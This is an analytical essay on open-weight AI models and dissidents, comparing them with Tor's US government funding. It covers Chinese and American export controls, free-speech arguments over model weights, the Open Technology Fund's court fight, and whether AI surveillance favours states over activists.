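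Reuters reported in July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. One option was to forbid public release. By August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw a tiered policy taking shape. Companies could freely publish models with basic abilities, but would need a security review for frontier models and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China. Özcan and colleagues had also proposed tiers, to base openness on demonstrated safety, but the same system would let a censor decide what foreigners may download.

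On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state press, counts 23 AI-related additions. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or central government work. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes restrictions that also cover leading models in general. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the restrictions apply to deploying restricted models overseas but exclude API access, in which other companies' software sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers.

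That is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which cut off foreigners who were sending prompts to servers in the United States. Beijing's draft would let foreigners send prompts to China but might stop them from obtaining the model itself. If Chinese officials treat publishing weights as an export, the activists who now rely on Kimi or Qwen could use future versions only by letting a Chinese company read what they write. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. That turn is not certain, because restricted technology can still be exported with a licence, and Cheung and Wang argue that open releases benefit Beijing, for example by giving Chinese chipmakers popular models to design for.

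The United States has done less about publication. Its first rule on weights, in January 2025, would have required companies to get a licence before sending closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to partners in many countries. The rule exempted any model that the developer published, because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. The department began to withdraw the rule in May 2025, as *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts, before companies had to comply. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review before release, and Californian law requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents.

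The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It requires developers of the most powerful models, including open ones, to assess and reduce their risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Commission can also order a developer to "recall" a model, though for published weights this could mean little more than deleting the official copy.

### Chips, websites and clouds

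A government that can't give orders to a developer may be able to withhold chips from it. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the American chip controls a failure because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed over three years of tightening. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so they may still have had an effect. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders say their country is about two years behind and blame a shortage of computing power. By contrast, Hedlin cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The chip controls have probably delayed Chinese models and made them more expensive, as the encryption controls did with browsers that had strong encryption.

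Export controls on chips are also under the same commercial pressure. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let NVIDIA sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying them, to help domestic chipmakers. According to an analysis for Just Security, a legal site, export controls can still gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

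After a model is released, a government can only target the places where people get it and run it. *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), by Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban could work through Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. The article compares models with guns and pirated films, which governments ban without expecting to eliminate them.

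Companies that rent out servers would be more useful to a censor or a regulator than companies that host model files. People can share a model file without Hugging Face. When Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, it spread through BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another. Running a very large model is harder to hide, because most people who want to use one have to rent a server, and a government can require the server's owner to refuse them. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) wants policymakers to give up on export controls and look to the companies that provide access.

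Such a ban would stop most American businesses from using a model but would do very little to stop a foreign intelligence service. It would also have little effect on the use of small models, since they run on laptops. That would help a dissident, who is likely to be using a small model anyway, but she would have fewer good ones to choose from if companies stopped publishing models that their business customers could not legally use. Foreign governments could ignore an American ban. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which have both built national models on Qwen, have much more to fear from a Chinese decision to stop publishing.

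In July 2026 the newsletter writer Tom Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Zhou reports that by mid-October Washington had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Listing Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but wouldn't by itself stop Americans from downloading Kimi.

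### Are weights speech?

An American ban would end up in court, and the publisher would cite Bernstein. Rozenshtein thinks the publisher should lose, because people use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly control a machine. A skilled engineer can understand a short program by reading it, but nobody can understand a model by reading billions of numbers. Rozenshtein doesn't think weights count as speech just because people learn about models by studying them. He borrows an argument from Orin Kerr, another law professor, that a padlock isn't speech even though the best way to learn how one works is to take it apart.

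By contrast, a July 2024 article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of human expression and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" themselves. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, a test that governments usually fail. The government would have to show that it had a compelling reason for the restriction and that no milder one would work.

The First Amendment protects films even though nobody can read a film's file, so the fact that people can't read model weights is a weaker argument against protecting them than it seems. A better distinction is that a film file contains something a person meant to say, while much of what a model will write is unknown even to its developer. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes this point using a chatbot's opinion of the Beatles, which everyone at the company might reject. It still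 accepts that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional.

Readers also have rights, and *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) relies partly on Americans' right to receive information from any source. Rozenshtein concedes that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using models, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. But he replies that most people use ChatGPT and similar services and don't need the weights. That is still as fair a description of most users as it was in 2024, but it is a poor answer to someone who needs a model whose operator can't read her prompts, because for now she can hardly get one without open weights.

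US law may also limit the government's power to license open models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though it warns that a licence requirement could still be challenged as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are protected and would build speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees obstacles beyond speech, arguing that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open weights.

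If a court follows *Corley*, the government's reason for acting will matter more than whether a model is called speech. A rule against publishing models that can break into power stations would have a good chance of surviving, because it targets what the models can do. If the government banned Chinese models for repeating Chinese propaganda, the ban would probably fail because it targets the content of their output. In 1965, in a case over a copy of the *Peking Review*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it.

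An American who wanted to download the next Kimi model could cite that case, but it wouldn't help if the Chinese government had told Moonshot not to publish the model.

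## Who paid for the tools, and what did the funding do to them?

For most of Tor's history, the US government was its largest funder. Many people suspected that the government had paid for a secret way into the network, but nobody has found one. The clearest harm from the funding came when it stopped in 2025, because many projects had come to depend on one government.

### From the Naval Research Laboratory to the State Department

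In 1995 David Goldschlag, Michael Reed and Paul Syverson, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory, set out to let people use the internet without revealing who was talking to whom. If only the Navy used the network, anyone who connected to it would obviously be working for the Navy, so they needed strangers to use and trust it. According to the Tor Project's own history, the network needed operators with different interests. Tor's developers therefore published the code under a free licence when they launched the network in October 2002. The Tor Project is the nonprofit that now maintains Tor.

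The laboratory sponsored Tor until 2004, according to Free Haven Project's *People*, a page from Tor's early website. EFF took over that November. The Tor Project became a nonprofit in 2006, and US government money was soon paying for most of its work. In the year to June 2019, more than half of its support came from sources other than the US government for the first time since 2005, according to the Tor Project's *Transparency, Openness, and Our 2018 and 2019 Finances* (2020). The table combines figures from that post and two others by the Tor Project, *Transparency, Openness, and our 2015 Financials* and *Transparency, Openness, and Our 2023-2024 Financials*. The last column multiplies revenue by share.

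| Period | Tor's revenue | Share from the US government | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3.3 million | 85% | $2.8 million |
| January to June 2018 | $1.8 million | 70% | $1.2 million |
| July 2018 to June 2019 | $4.9 million | 42% | $2.1 million |
| July 2023 to June 2024 | $7.3 million | 35% | $2.6 million |

The US government's share of Tor's funding more than halved between 2015 and 2024, but the amount hardly changed. Tor became less dependent on that money because other funders gave more, including the Swedish government, the VPN company Mullvad and individual donors, who contributed $1.1 million in 2023–24. The share did not fall steadily, and in 2021–22 it was back at 53.5 percent.

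The State Department's human rights bureau supplied $2.1 million of the American money that year. It paid for work on getting past the Chinese filter, a VPN app for Android phones, a more secure rewrite of the relay software and a search for malicious relays.

### Clinton's speech and the grants that followed

Hillary Clinton set out the policy behind such grants on 21 January 2010 in *Internet Freedom* (Clinton, 2010). She proposed a "freedom to connect", meaning that governments should not stop people from reaching the internet, websites or one another, and compared it to freedom of assembly. She also announced support for new circumvention tools and for groups that would translate them into local languages and train people to use them.

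The speech was less naive than its critics sometimes suggested. Clinton said that technologies "do not take sides in the struggle for freedom and progress", and warned that governments could use them to crush dissent. She was less clear about anonymity. She said that people who recruited terrorists or distributed stolen intellectual property could not separate their online actions from their real identities, but that this must not become an excuse for violating the privacy of peaceful dissidents. Tor can't treat the two groups differently, because its relays have no information about what a user is doing or why. When an audience member asked about the conflict, Clinton said the government should "err on the side of openness".

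The United States was already paying for such tools before the speech, as Clinton acknowledged, but the programme grew after it. In a second speech, in February 2011, she compared the programme to venture capital, because the department was spreading its money over many tools in case some failed.

Money also came from the agency that runs America's foreign broadcasting, now called the US Agency for Global Media. It had an interest in circumvention because its audiences in China and Iran couldn't otherwise reach its websites. In 2012 Radio Free Asia, one of its broadcasters, set up the Open Technology Fund, which became a separate nonprofit in 2019. In the defence act for 2021, Congress required the agency to give the fund a grant every year.

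The Open Technology Fund claims in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that over two billion people use technology it has supported, and that more than 45 million reach the uncensored internet through VPNs it pays for. Most of the two billion presumably use WhatsApp, which adopted the encryption built by Signal's developers. The fund gave those developers about $3 million between 2013 and 2016. Few of those users live under dictatorship, and few have heard of the fund, but the grants were a great bargain because anyone could use the code, once it was published, without another payment from the fund.

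VPNs are different because someone has to pay for servers and traffic every month. Hogg (2026), in *Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund*, told a congressional committee that the fund's large circumvention tools cost an average of 7 cents per user per month and had up to 46 million monthly users in 2024, five times as many as in 2021. Multiplying those figures gives about $39 million a year, nearly as much as the $43.5 million Congress set aside for the fund. The user numbers come from the fund and the agency above it, and both benefit from reporting large ones. Even if the true number were half as large, the service would still be cheap.

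### Haystack

The internet freedom agenda had its most embarrassing failure within months of Clinton's first speech. After the Iranian protests of June 2009, Austin Heap, a young programmer in San Francisco, announced Haystack, a program that would hide an Iranian user's requests inside innocent-looking web traffic. American sanctions made it illegal to send such software to Iran without a licence, which the government gave Heap in the spring of 2010. The press treated him as a hero, and the *Guardian* named him its innovator of the year.

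No independent expert had examined Haystack. Heap kept the code secret, arguing that Iran's censors would otherwise study it. In September 2010 Evgeny Morozov began publicly asking for evidence that the program worked. Jacob Appelbaum, who worked for Tor, and some colleagues then obtained a copy, broke its protection within hours and concluded that it could expose its users. Heap stopped the tests in Iran, and Daniel Colascione, who had written most of the program, resigned.

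The government had licensed Haystack but hadn't paid for it. Officials who grant a sanctions licence decide whether an export is lawful, not whether the software is safe, but journalists and potential users could easily mistake the licence for a recommendation. A few days of outside review before the publicity would have prevented the affair. According to Hogg, the law governing the Open Technology Fund now requires independent technical review and security checks. Heap's argument for secrecy was weak because Tor's design had been public since 2004, and censors who studied it learned to recognise its traffic but not to read it.

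### Did American money make users look like foreign agents?

Morozov objected more broadly to the State Department's enthusiasm. During the 2009 Iranian protests, a department official asked Twitter to postpone maintenance that would have taken the site offline. Morozov argued that such gestures encouraged authoritarian governments to see American websites as instruments of American policy, and the people who used them as its agents. Clinton's speech gave those governments more reason for this view, because she said that promoting internet freedom would align America's principles with its economic goals and strategic priorities.

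Taking American money is more dangerous than downloading Tor. A group that accepts a State Department grant has a contract and a bank transfer that prosecutors can show in court. Using Tor creates no such link to the department, and many users have no political purpose. The Navy wanted strangers on the network so that using it would not identify someone as working for the government.

Even so, the funding probably makes some people reluctant to use the tools. The title of one of Tor's State Department projects described using Tor to open up the uncensored internet quickly in China, Hong Kong and Tibet. A Chinese official could quote it as evidence that Tor serves American foreign policy. It is hard to know how much difference the funding makes, because governments call their critics foreign agents with or without evidence. When Russia blocked Tor's website in December 2021, regulators objected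 that it helped people to reach banned material, and did not need to mention who paid for it.

### Could the money buy influence over the code?

*OSINT Analysis of the TOR Foundation* (2018) reports a "growing feeling" that Tor might not be as independent of the US government as it claimed. The suspicion is natural, since an intelligence agency could learn a lot from an anonymity network it secretly controlled.

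The Tor Project has two replies. The first is that it publishes its source code, the specifications the code is supposed to follow, and the research papers that explain the design, so outsiders can look for mistakes or tricks at each level. University researchers do this constantly, and the Tor Project also lists six security and privacy audits from 2023 to 2025. The second reply comes from Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, who wrote that the project approaches funders with a plan and a price, and that nobody ever comes to it and says "I'll pay you $X to do Y."

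Open code is a good but imperfect defence against hidden back doors, because reviewers can miss a subtle flaw. It does not stop funders from influencing what gets done first. Dingledine more or less concedes this when he writes that unrestricted donations let the Tor Project work on important tasks it "can't convince a funder to care enough about". By 2024 the project was describing its government-funded work as a response to "specific contract or funding opportunities". The Open Technology Fund paid the project to help American broadcasters set up versions of their sites that people can reach only through Tor. This is useful to readers in censored countries, but Tor's developers might have chosen something else if the money had come without conditions.

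The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 are the best evidence on whether Tor had a back door. In an internal presentation called "Tor Stinks", NSA analysts admitted that they would never be able to identify all of Tor's users all the time, though with a lot of manual work they could identify a very small fraction. The agency also attacked flaws in Firefox, the browser on which Tor's own browser is based. It would not have needed these methods if it had a back door. The Tor Project writes that the documents upheld assurances that Tor could not be cracked. That is a fair description of the network, but it overstates the security of the browser.

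The disclosures therefore discredited the sponsor much more than the tool. American diplomats found it difficult to lecture other governments about online privacy after the world had learned how much the NSA collected. But the NSA and the State Department wanted different things from Tor, and two years after the disclosures, American agencies still supplied 85 percent of its revenue.

The US government kept funding Tor while also attacking it. In the first half of 2014, researchers at a Carnegie Mellon University institute funded by the Defense Department ran relays that could identify some of Tor's users. The FBI later obtained their results with a subpoena. Tor's developers discovered the relays in July, removed them and fixed the weakness, which suggests that American funding had not made them obedient to the government.

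### What happened when the money stopped

The risk that the sponsor would lose interest was more serious than the risk that it would interfere with the code, though critics had spent years looking for signs of interference. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump suspended foreign aid for 90 days for a review. EFF reported that the State Department then suspended its contracts with hundreds of organisations, including developers of privacy and anti-censorship tools. Tech Policy Press' *The US Just Logged Off From Internet Freedom* describes the human rights bureau's main internet freedom programme as gone and its funding for open-source encryption tools as cut to zero.

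One early loss was Toosheh, which sent bundles of news, lessons and entertainment to Iranians by satellite. Its nonprofit operator stopped the service because of the U.S. funding freeze, according to Briefly's *U.S. funding break leaves Iran internet freedom projects in peril*. At least 3 million Iranians had used it since its launch. Toosheh could keep working during a shutdown because it didn't need Iran's internet connection, but it still depended on U.S. funding.

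The Open Technology Fund had more legal protection. On 15 March 2025 Kari Lake, who was running the broadcasting agency for the administration, ended the fund's grant by letter, saying it "no longer effectuates agency priorities". The fund sued five days later. It told the court that the grant covered about 98 percent of its budget and that, without it, the fund would have to end 149 project contracts and cut off its VPN users immediately.

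The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake* records what followed:

- On 27 March 2025, just before a hearing, the agency withdrew the termination. It then withheld the payments for April, May and June.
- On 20 June Judge Royce Lamberth ordered it to pay the arrears and to keep paying every month until September.
- On 25 November Lamberth issued a second order, covering the rest of the money for the 2025 financial year.
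- The agency appealed in January 2026. On 26 March, before the appeals court had heard the case, Lamberth granted the fund summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. He found that the agency had broken the law by withholding money that Congress had granted.
- The two sides agreed to drop the appeal, and the appeals court dismissed it on 15 April. On 24 July they told Lamberth that the fund had received its 2025 money.

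Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026) reports that $43.5 million was at stake. The Open Technology Fund won, but the last of the money arrived up to ten months after the end of the financial year it was meant for. A VPN company that relies on such a grant needs reserves or credit to pay for its servers while it waits. The fund won because Congress had named it in a statute and set the amount. Most State Department grantees lack this protection because the department normally chooses whom to support.

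Tor had other supporters and kept going, but its government funding shrank. In the year to June 2025 it spent about $565,000 from two State Department programmes, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 409129* (2026), a copy of a federal filing. The year before, it received $2.1 million from the human rights bureau, though the comparison is rough because one figure is spending and the other is revenue. The Ford Foundation has given it $600,000 for the two years to January 2027.

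In 2026 the Tor Project also tried asking the public, using a method called quadratic funding. Sponsors provide a pool of money, and small donors decide how to divide it. In the standard version, a project's score is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's donation. A hundred people giving $4 each produce a score of 40,000, while one person giving $400 produces a score of 400. The organisers then share out the pool according to the scores. As OONI, a group that measures internet censorship, explained to its supporters, a project with hundreds of small donors can therefore receive more than one with a few rich ones.

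The campaign raised more than $200,000 for ten privacy tools, about a tenth of what one State Department bureau had given Tor alone in 2023–24. TechRadar's *Forget big donors* cited the campaign as proof that many small donors can fund internet freedom, but part of the money came from the cryptocurrency groups that supplied the pool. Small donors can help Tor get through a year of poor funding, but nothing so far suggests that they could replace US government money.

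### The dispute over the fund's future

Congress gave the Open Technology Fund $40.5 million for 2026. In April, Hogg of the Foundation for American Innovation asked for at least $60 million for 2027. He supports cutting the broadcasting agency but wants to spare the fund. The administration's budget would instead move all international broadcasting money into a State Department account, and the secretary of state would not have to fund any organisation at its previous level.

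A bipartisan group of senators, led by the Republican Marsha Blackburn, wants to use the annual defence bill to protect the fund. Their amendment would give it $50 million a year and make it an independent corporation whose board chooses its own successors. The agency would lose its power to approve or remove the fund's leaders, and the State Department would still have no power to direct the fund's work. The Senate did not adopt the amendment, but as of 1 December, negotiators could still add it to the final bill.

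*Lame-Duck Lawmakers Plot $50 Million Annual Taxpayer Giveaway To An Untouchable Nonprofit* (DataRepublican, 2026), published in the conservative *Daily Wire*, attacks the plan throughout but makes one good point. The fund would depend on public money without a required annual audit and without having to answer freedom of information requests. It already keeps the names of its foreign grantees out of its public tax filings, obviously because Iran's police could use a published list to make arrests. But most of the money goes to three VPN suppliers, Psiphon, nthLink and Lantern, whose names are already public. Congress could protect the fund from another Kari Lake and still require an audit.

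### Who pays for open models

Tor needs a few million dollars every year, while a leading open model needs a large sum each time its developer trains a new version. At $2 an hour per chip, the computing for the largest Llama 3.1 model cost Meta about $60 million, or eight years of Tor's revenue. DeepSeek's reported figure for V3 is about $5.6 million at the same price. A year of Tor's revenue could have covered that, but not the earlier experiments, the researchers' salaries or the next model.

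Charities and small donors are unlikely to pay for the best open models. Companies pay for them and have commercial reasons to give them away. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 but requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and its income from selling access has reportedly tripled since the release. Nvidia supports open models because it sells the chips they run on.

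None of these companies publishes models mainly to help dissidents, whereas the State Department paid for Tor's circumvention work for that purpose. This is partly an advantage, because an Iranian who downloads Qwen looks like any other programmer, and no prosecutor can point to an American grant. But nobody is paying Alibaba to improve Qwen's Persian or remove its political censorship, as the State Department paid Tor to improve access from China.

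American policy has favoured open models, at least on paper, since July 2025, when the Trump administration's AI Action Plan argued that they had strategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan called on the government to support open models, mainly by making computing power easier to get, but left developers to decide whether to publish their models. The next month, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised a combined $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, to build fully open models for scientists. Their funding is the closest American equivalent to the grants that paid for Tor, though the intended users are researchers.

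The policy has not made the United States the main supplier of open models. Sharma writes that American AI companies treat them as a side project. Officials spent the summer of 2026 considering sanctions on Moonshot, whose model was among the best that anyone could download. The administration wants the world to use American open models, not necessarily the best ones available.

### China's reasons for allowing open models

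In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading this as a promise. In his next point Xi called for security and control, and Chinese rules on generative AI give development and security equal emphasis. Webster thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. It could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 but did not, so it evidently did not consider either an unacceptable risk.

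According to Webster, open releases help China by showing that American chip controls have held its companies back less than people thought, and by undercutting the high prices of American rivals. They also suit companies that are short of chips, because other people's computers handle users' requests.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to end the releases. Chinese internet users have to verify their identity, the platforms that reach large audiences are under surveillance, and the models are trained to observe some political limits. The most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. An activist who used one to organise against the Party would still have to contact other people on networks the government watches. Webster thinks the hacking abilities of a future model are more likely to change officials' minds.

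This should make supporters of open models uneasy. Beijing may allow such models partly because it does not expect them to help its opponents much. If Webster is right, though, activists can also use Chinese models without giving Beijing much reason to withdraw them. In October, two months after Webster wrote, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls, which suggest that policy is already shifting towards control for reasons that have little to do with dissidents.

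### What happens to users if a sponsor stops

VPN users lose the most, and soonest, when funding ends, because their connection stops working once nobody pays for the servers. Tor users have more time because volunteers run the relays, but without paid developers to counter new kinds of blocking, Tor will gradually stop working in the countries where people need it most.

Nobody has to keep repairing a downloaded model in this way, because a government can't block a program that doesn't use the network. A circumvention tool may be useless in China after two years, but a downloaded model can still translate a leaflet or summarise a law as well as it did at first, even as newer models increasingly outperform it.

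She does lose the next version. Sharma argues that countries building on Chinese models depend on future releases, and compares their position to that of countries that bought Huawei's telephone networks. American officials feared that Huawei's equipment hid a back door, but nobody has publicly confirmed that China used one for espionage. China's real power came from being the supplier that customers had to return to. Similarly, people searched Tor's code for an American back door, but the harm came from a cancelled payment.

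The comparison with Huawei exaggerates the danger for an individual. A country that has trained its engineers and built its services around Qwen would find it expensive to switch, but a dissident can replace the model on her laptop in an afternoon if another good one exists. The risk for her is that several sponsors stop releasing models at once, because they have similar reasons for publishing them. Governments may come to see the best models as too dangerous to release, or companies may find that giving them away no longer brings in customers. Activists would then have no equivalent of Tor's volunteer relay operators to train new models.

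A public fund could reduce that risk, though it would probably do better to adapt existing models than to train its own. Retraining a published model to remove censorship or improve its Persian costs far less than building a new one. Like Signal's code, the retrained model would keep working after the grant ended. The Open Technology Fund would have to weigh this work against providing VPN access, which costs it less than a dollar per person per year.

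## Does equal access to a tool favour the weaker side?

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell argued that weapons that are expensive and hard to make, such as tanks, battleships and bombing planes, help governments, while cheap and simple ones, such as muskets, rifles and hand grenades, give ordinary people a chance. He complained that newspapers were printing diagrams of protons and neutrons when the urgent question about the atom bomb was "How difficult are these things to manufacture?"

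Orwell wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". He didn't explain why rifles helped rebels when every army also had them. A likely reason is that a rifle is useless without someone willing to fire it, so a poor side could win if it had many people willing to fight.

### Stanley's three tests

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union applied Orwell's contrast to language models in a series of four articles. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) wrote that ChatGPT looked like a tank when it appeared in November 2022, because only a few giant companies had the money, data and experts to build it. By August 2025 he saw reasons to hope that language models would turn out more like muskets. He proposed watching who can train a model, whether people can run good models on their own hardware, and whether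 open models keep up with closed ones.

In *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, Stanley (2025) was cautiously hopeful about training. He noted that GPT-4 reportedly cost over $100 million to train, but thought the gains from building ever bigger models were levelling off, which would let smaller organisations catch up. That premise looks much weaker now, since the leading models improved quickly in 2026. His warning about running costs has held up better. A model that reasons at length or reads long documents needs far more computing for each answer, which favours whoever owns the most machines.

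Stanley (2025) was more optimistic about local models. In *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?*, he wrote that by late 2024 a laptop could run a model as good as the original GPT-4. But he doubted that most people would bother to run their own, just as nearly everyone uses Gmail or something like it even though anyone can run an email server. He also thought the gap between open and closed models had narrowed, and that secrets would be hard to keep because researchers like to publish their discoveries and people in Silicon Valley change jobs often.

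These are good tests for the danger Stanley had most in mind, a handful of companies controlling a tool that everyone depends on. They are less useful for a dissident whose opponent is a government. They show whether she can get the tool, but her government can get it at least as easily. Whether equal access helps her depends on what each side can do with the tool, which is very different for encryption and AI.

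### One key against ten thousand times the machines

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Suppose a state can try 10¹⁸ of them every second. To try them all, it would need

3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds, or about 10¹³ years

With 10,000 times as many machines, it would still need about a billion years to try every key, or half that on average to find the right one. The dissident's phone encrypts the message in a tiny fraction of a second.

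She could also offset the state's extra machines by using a longer key. Adding 14 bits multiplies the state's work by 16,384 and hardly slows her phone. This is why the weaker side still benefits when both sides use the same cipher.

The cipher protects the ministry's messages as well as hers, but the ministry loses the ability to read her messages, while she never had the means to intercept the ministry's. In Orwell's terms, there is no answer to a good cipher itself, so governments get around it by seizing phones, planting spyware or, in the 1990s, trying to limit the length of encryption keys.

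### What the same machines can do with a language model

With a language model, a state that has 10,000 times as many computers can do roughly 10,000 times as much work. Suppose a ministry wants to read 10 million messages a day, each about 200 tokens long:

10,000,000 × 200 = 2 billion tokens a day, or about 23,000 a second

If one processor handles 2,000 tokens a second, the ministry needs 12 of them. That speed is an illustrative assumption, and real speeds depend heavily on the model and the chip. But the conclusion holds even at 200 tokens a second. The ministry would then need about 116 processors, which would cost less than $6,000 a day at $2 an hour each.

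Human readers would cost far more. Two hundred tokens is about 150 words of English, so someone reading 250 words a minute could get through about 800 messages in an eight-hour shift. The ministry would need 12,500 readers a day.

If messages are end-to-end encrypted and the ministry can't decrypt them, however, the processors have nothing to read. As AI makes reading cheaper, encryption therefore becomes more valuable to people who use it, while people who post publicly or use a domestic app without it become more exposed.

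A model that reads every message also makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million messages concern a planned protest, and the model catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The police get 900 correct warnings and about 100,000 false ones. They can reduce the false alarms by setting a higher threshold for flagging a message, but the model will then miss more of the messages about the protest.

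Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A government that targets too many people punishes the innocent and provokes a backlash, but if it targets too few, its opponents have room to organise. They argue that better engineering can't remove the problem, because real threats are rare, citizens change how they talk, and local officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them. They expect governments to alternate between the two errors, tightening control at sensitive moments and then loosening it abruptly.

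Their main example is China's sudden retreat from its "zero covid" rules in December 2022, after nationwide protests in which people held up blank sheets of paper. It is a clear case of a government imposing too much control and then backing down, but the protesters' grievance was lockdowns, so it is weak evidence about errors in AI. The dilemma is much worse for arrests than for censorship, because police can't question 100,000 people a day but software can delete that many posts, and the ministry can cheaply have a second model check the first one's warnings. Wrongful deletions do cause the government some trouble, since Roberts found that users who notice censorship complain about it and keep writing.

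### The first assistant and the thousandth

Supporters of AI for activists argue that governments need the help less, even though they have more computers. In a BBC interview that the Human Rights Foundation published in July 2026, Gladstein said that dictators already have all the law firms, research units and design studios they want, and activists don't. After an earthquake in Venezuela, he said, the opposition leader Lilian Tintori used an agent to build a crowdfunding platform in hours, a job that would normally take weeks and thousands of dollars.

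The best argument that equal access favours the weaker side is that a first capable assistant may change what an activist group can do, while a thousandth would make little difference to a ministry. This holds even if the ministry uses AI too.

Whether equal access favours the weaker side depends on how much AI each side adds. Take a group with 20 staff and a ministry with 10,000, a ratio of 1 to 500. If AI adds the work of ten people to each side, the ratio improves to about 1 to 334. If AI doubles the work each person can do, the ratio remains 1 to 500, and the gap grows from 9,980 workers to the equivalent of 19,960. The ministry can afford much more AI than the group, so the group gains ground only if the ministry runs out of useful things for its AI to do.

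The benefit of extra help probably does run out for legal advice and web design. A tenth team of lawyers adds little to the first nine. But no dictatorship has ever had enough people to read everything its citizens write, so the thousandth assistant may be as useful for surveillance as the first, until the government is reading every message it can get.

Whether absolute or relative gains matter also depends on the task. A group that investigates corruption needs enough capacity to publish one solid report, and an absolute gain can give it that even if the ministry gains more. Someone hiding from the police is safer when they cannot search everywhere. If AI lets them do so, being able to design better leaflets with it would do little to protect her.

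When each side gets a tool also matters. *Closing the Gap* (2025), from CANVAS, which trains nonviolent movements, starts as Gladstein does from activists' shortage of money and staff. It concluded that governments had a significant upper hand, partly because activists got tools and training late. Open release may get tools to activists sooner, as Gladstein hopes, but it doesn't supply the training.

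### The people a dictator needs

By 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people. Such a network is expensive, and any of its members could leak a file or quietly stop reporting. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes the East German network as archaic compared with modern surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI dramatically reduces the labour needed to watch people on a large scale.

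The strongest reply to Gladstein is that a dictator, even one with plenty of lawyers, has always needed large numbers of people to cooperate, and AI could let him manage with fewer. If rifles helped rebels because somebody had to be willing to fire them, a tool that works without willing people lacks part of what made rifles democratic.

Informers matter especially because encryption offers no protection against them. Everyone in a Signal group can read its messages, including a police spy. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that post for several months to build up a history, then join the groups where protesters organise. Such personas could let a state read encrypted messages without breaking the encryption or recruiting human informers. A group of friends who have met in person would be much safer from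 this than a large group that admits strangers, which makes the close ties Gladwell wrote about more valuable than they were in 2010.

The argument also applies to the use of force. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Lawfare, 2025), the law professor Matthew Tokson wrote about AI pushing democracies towards authoritarianism. One reason, according to a summary in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, is that automated police or soldiers have no conscience and won't hesitate to fire on civilians. Human hesitation mattered in Tunisia, where Ben Ali fell because the army would not defend him.

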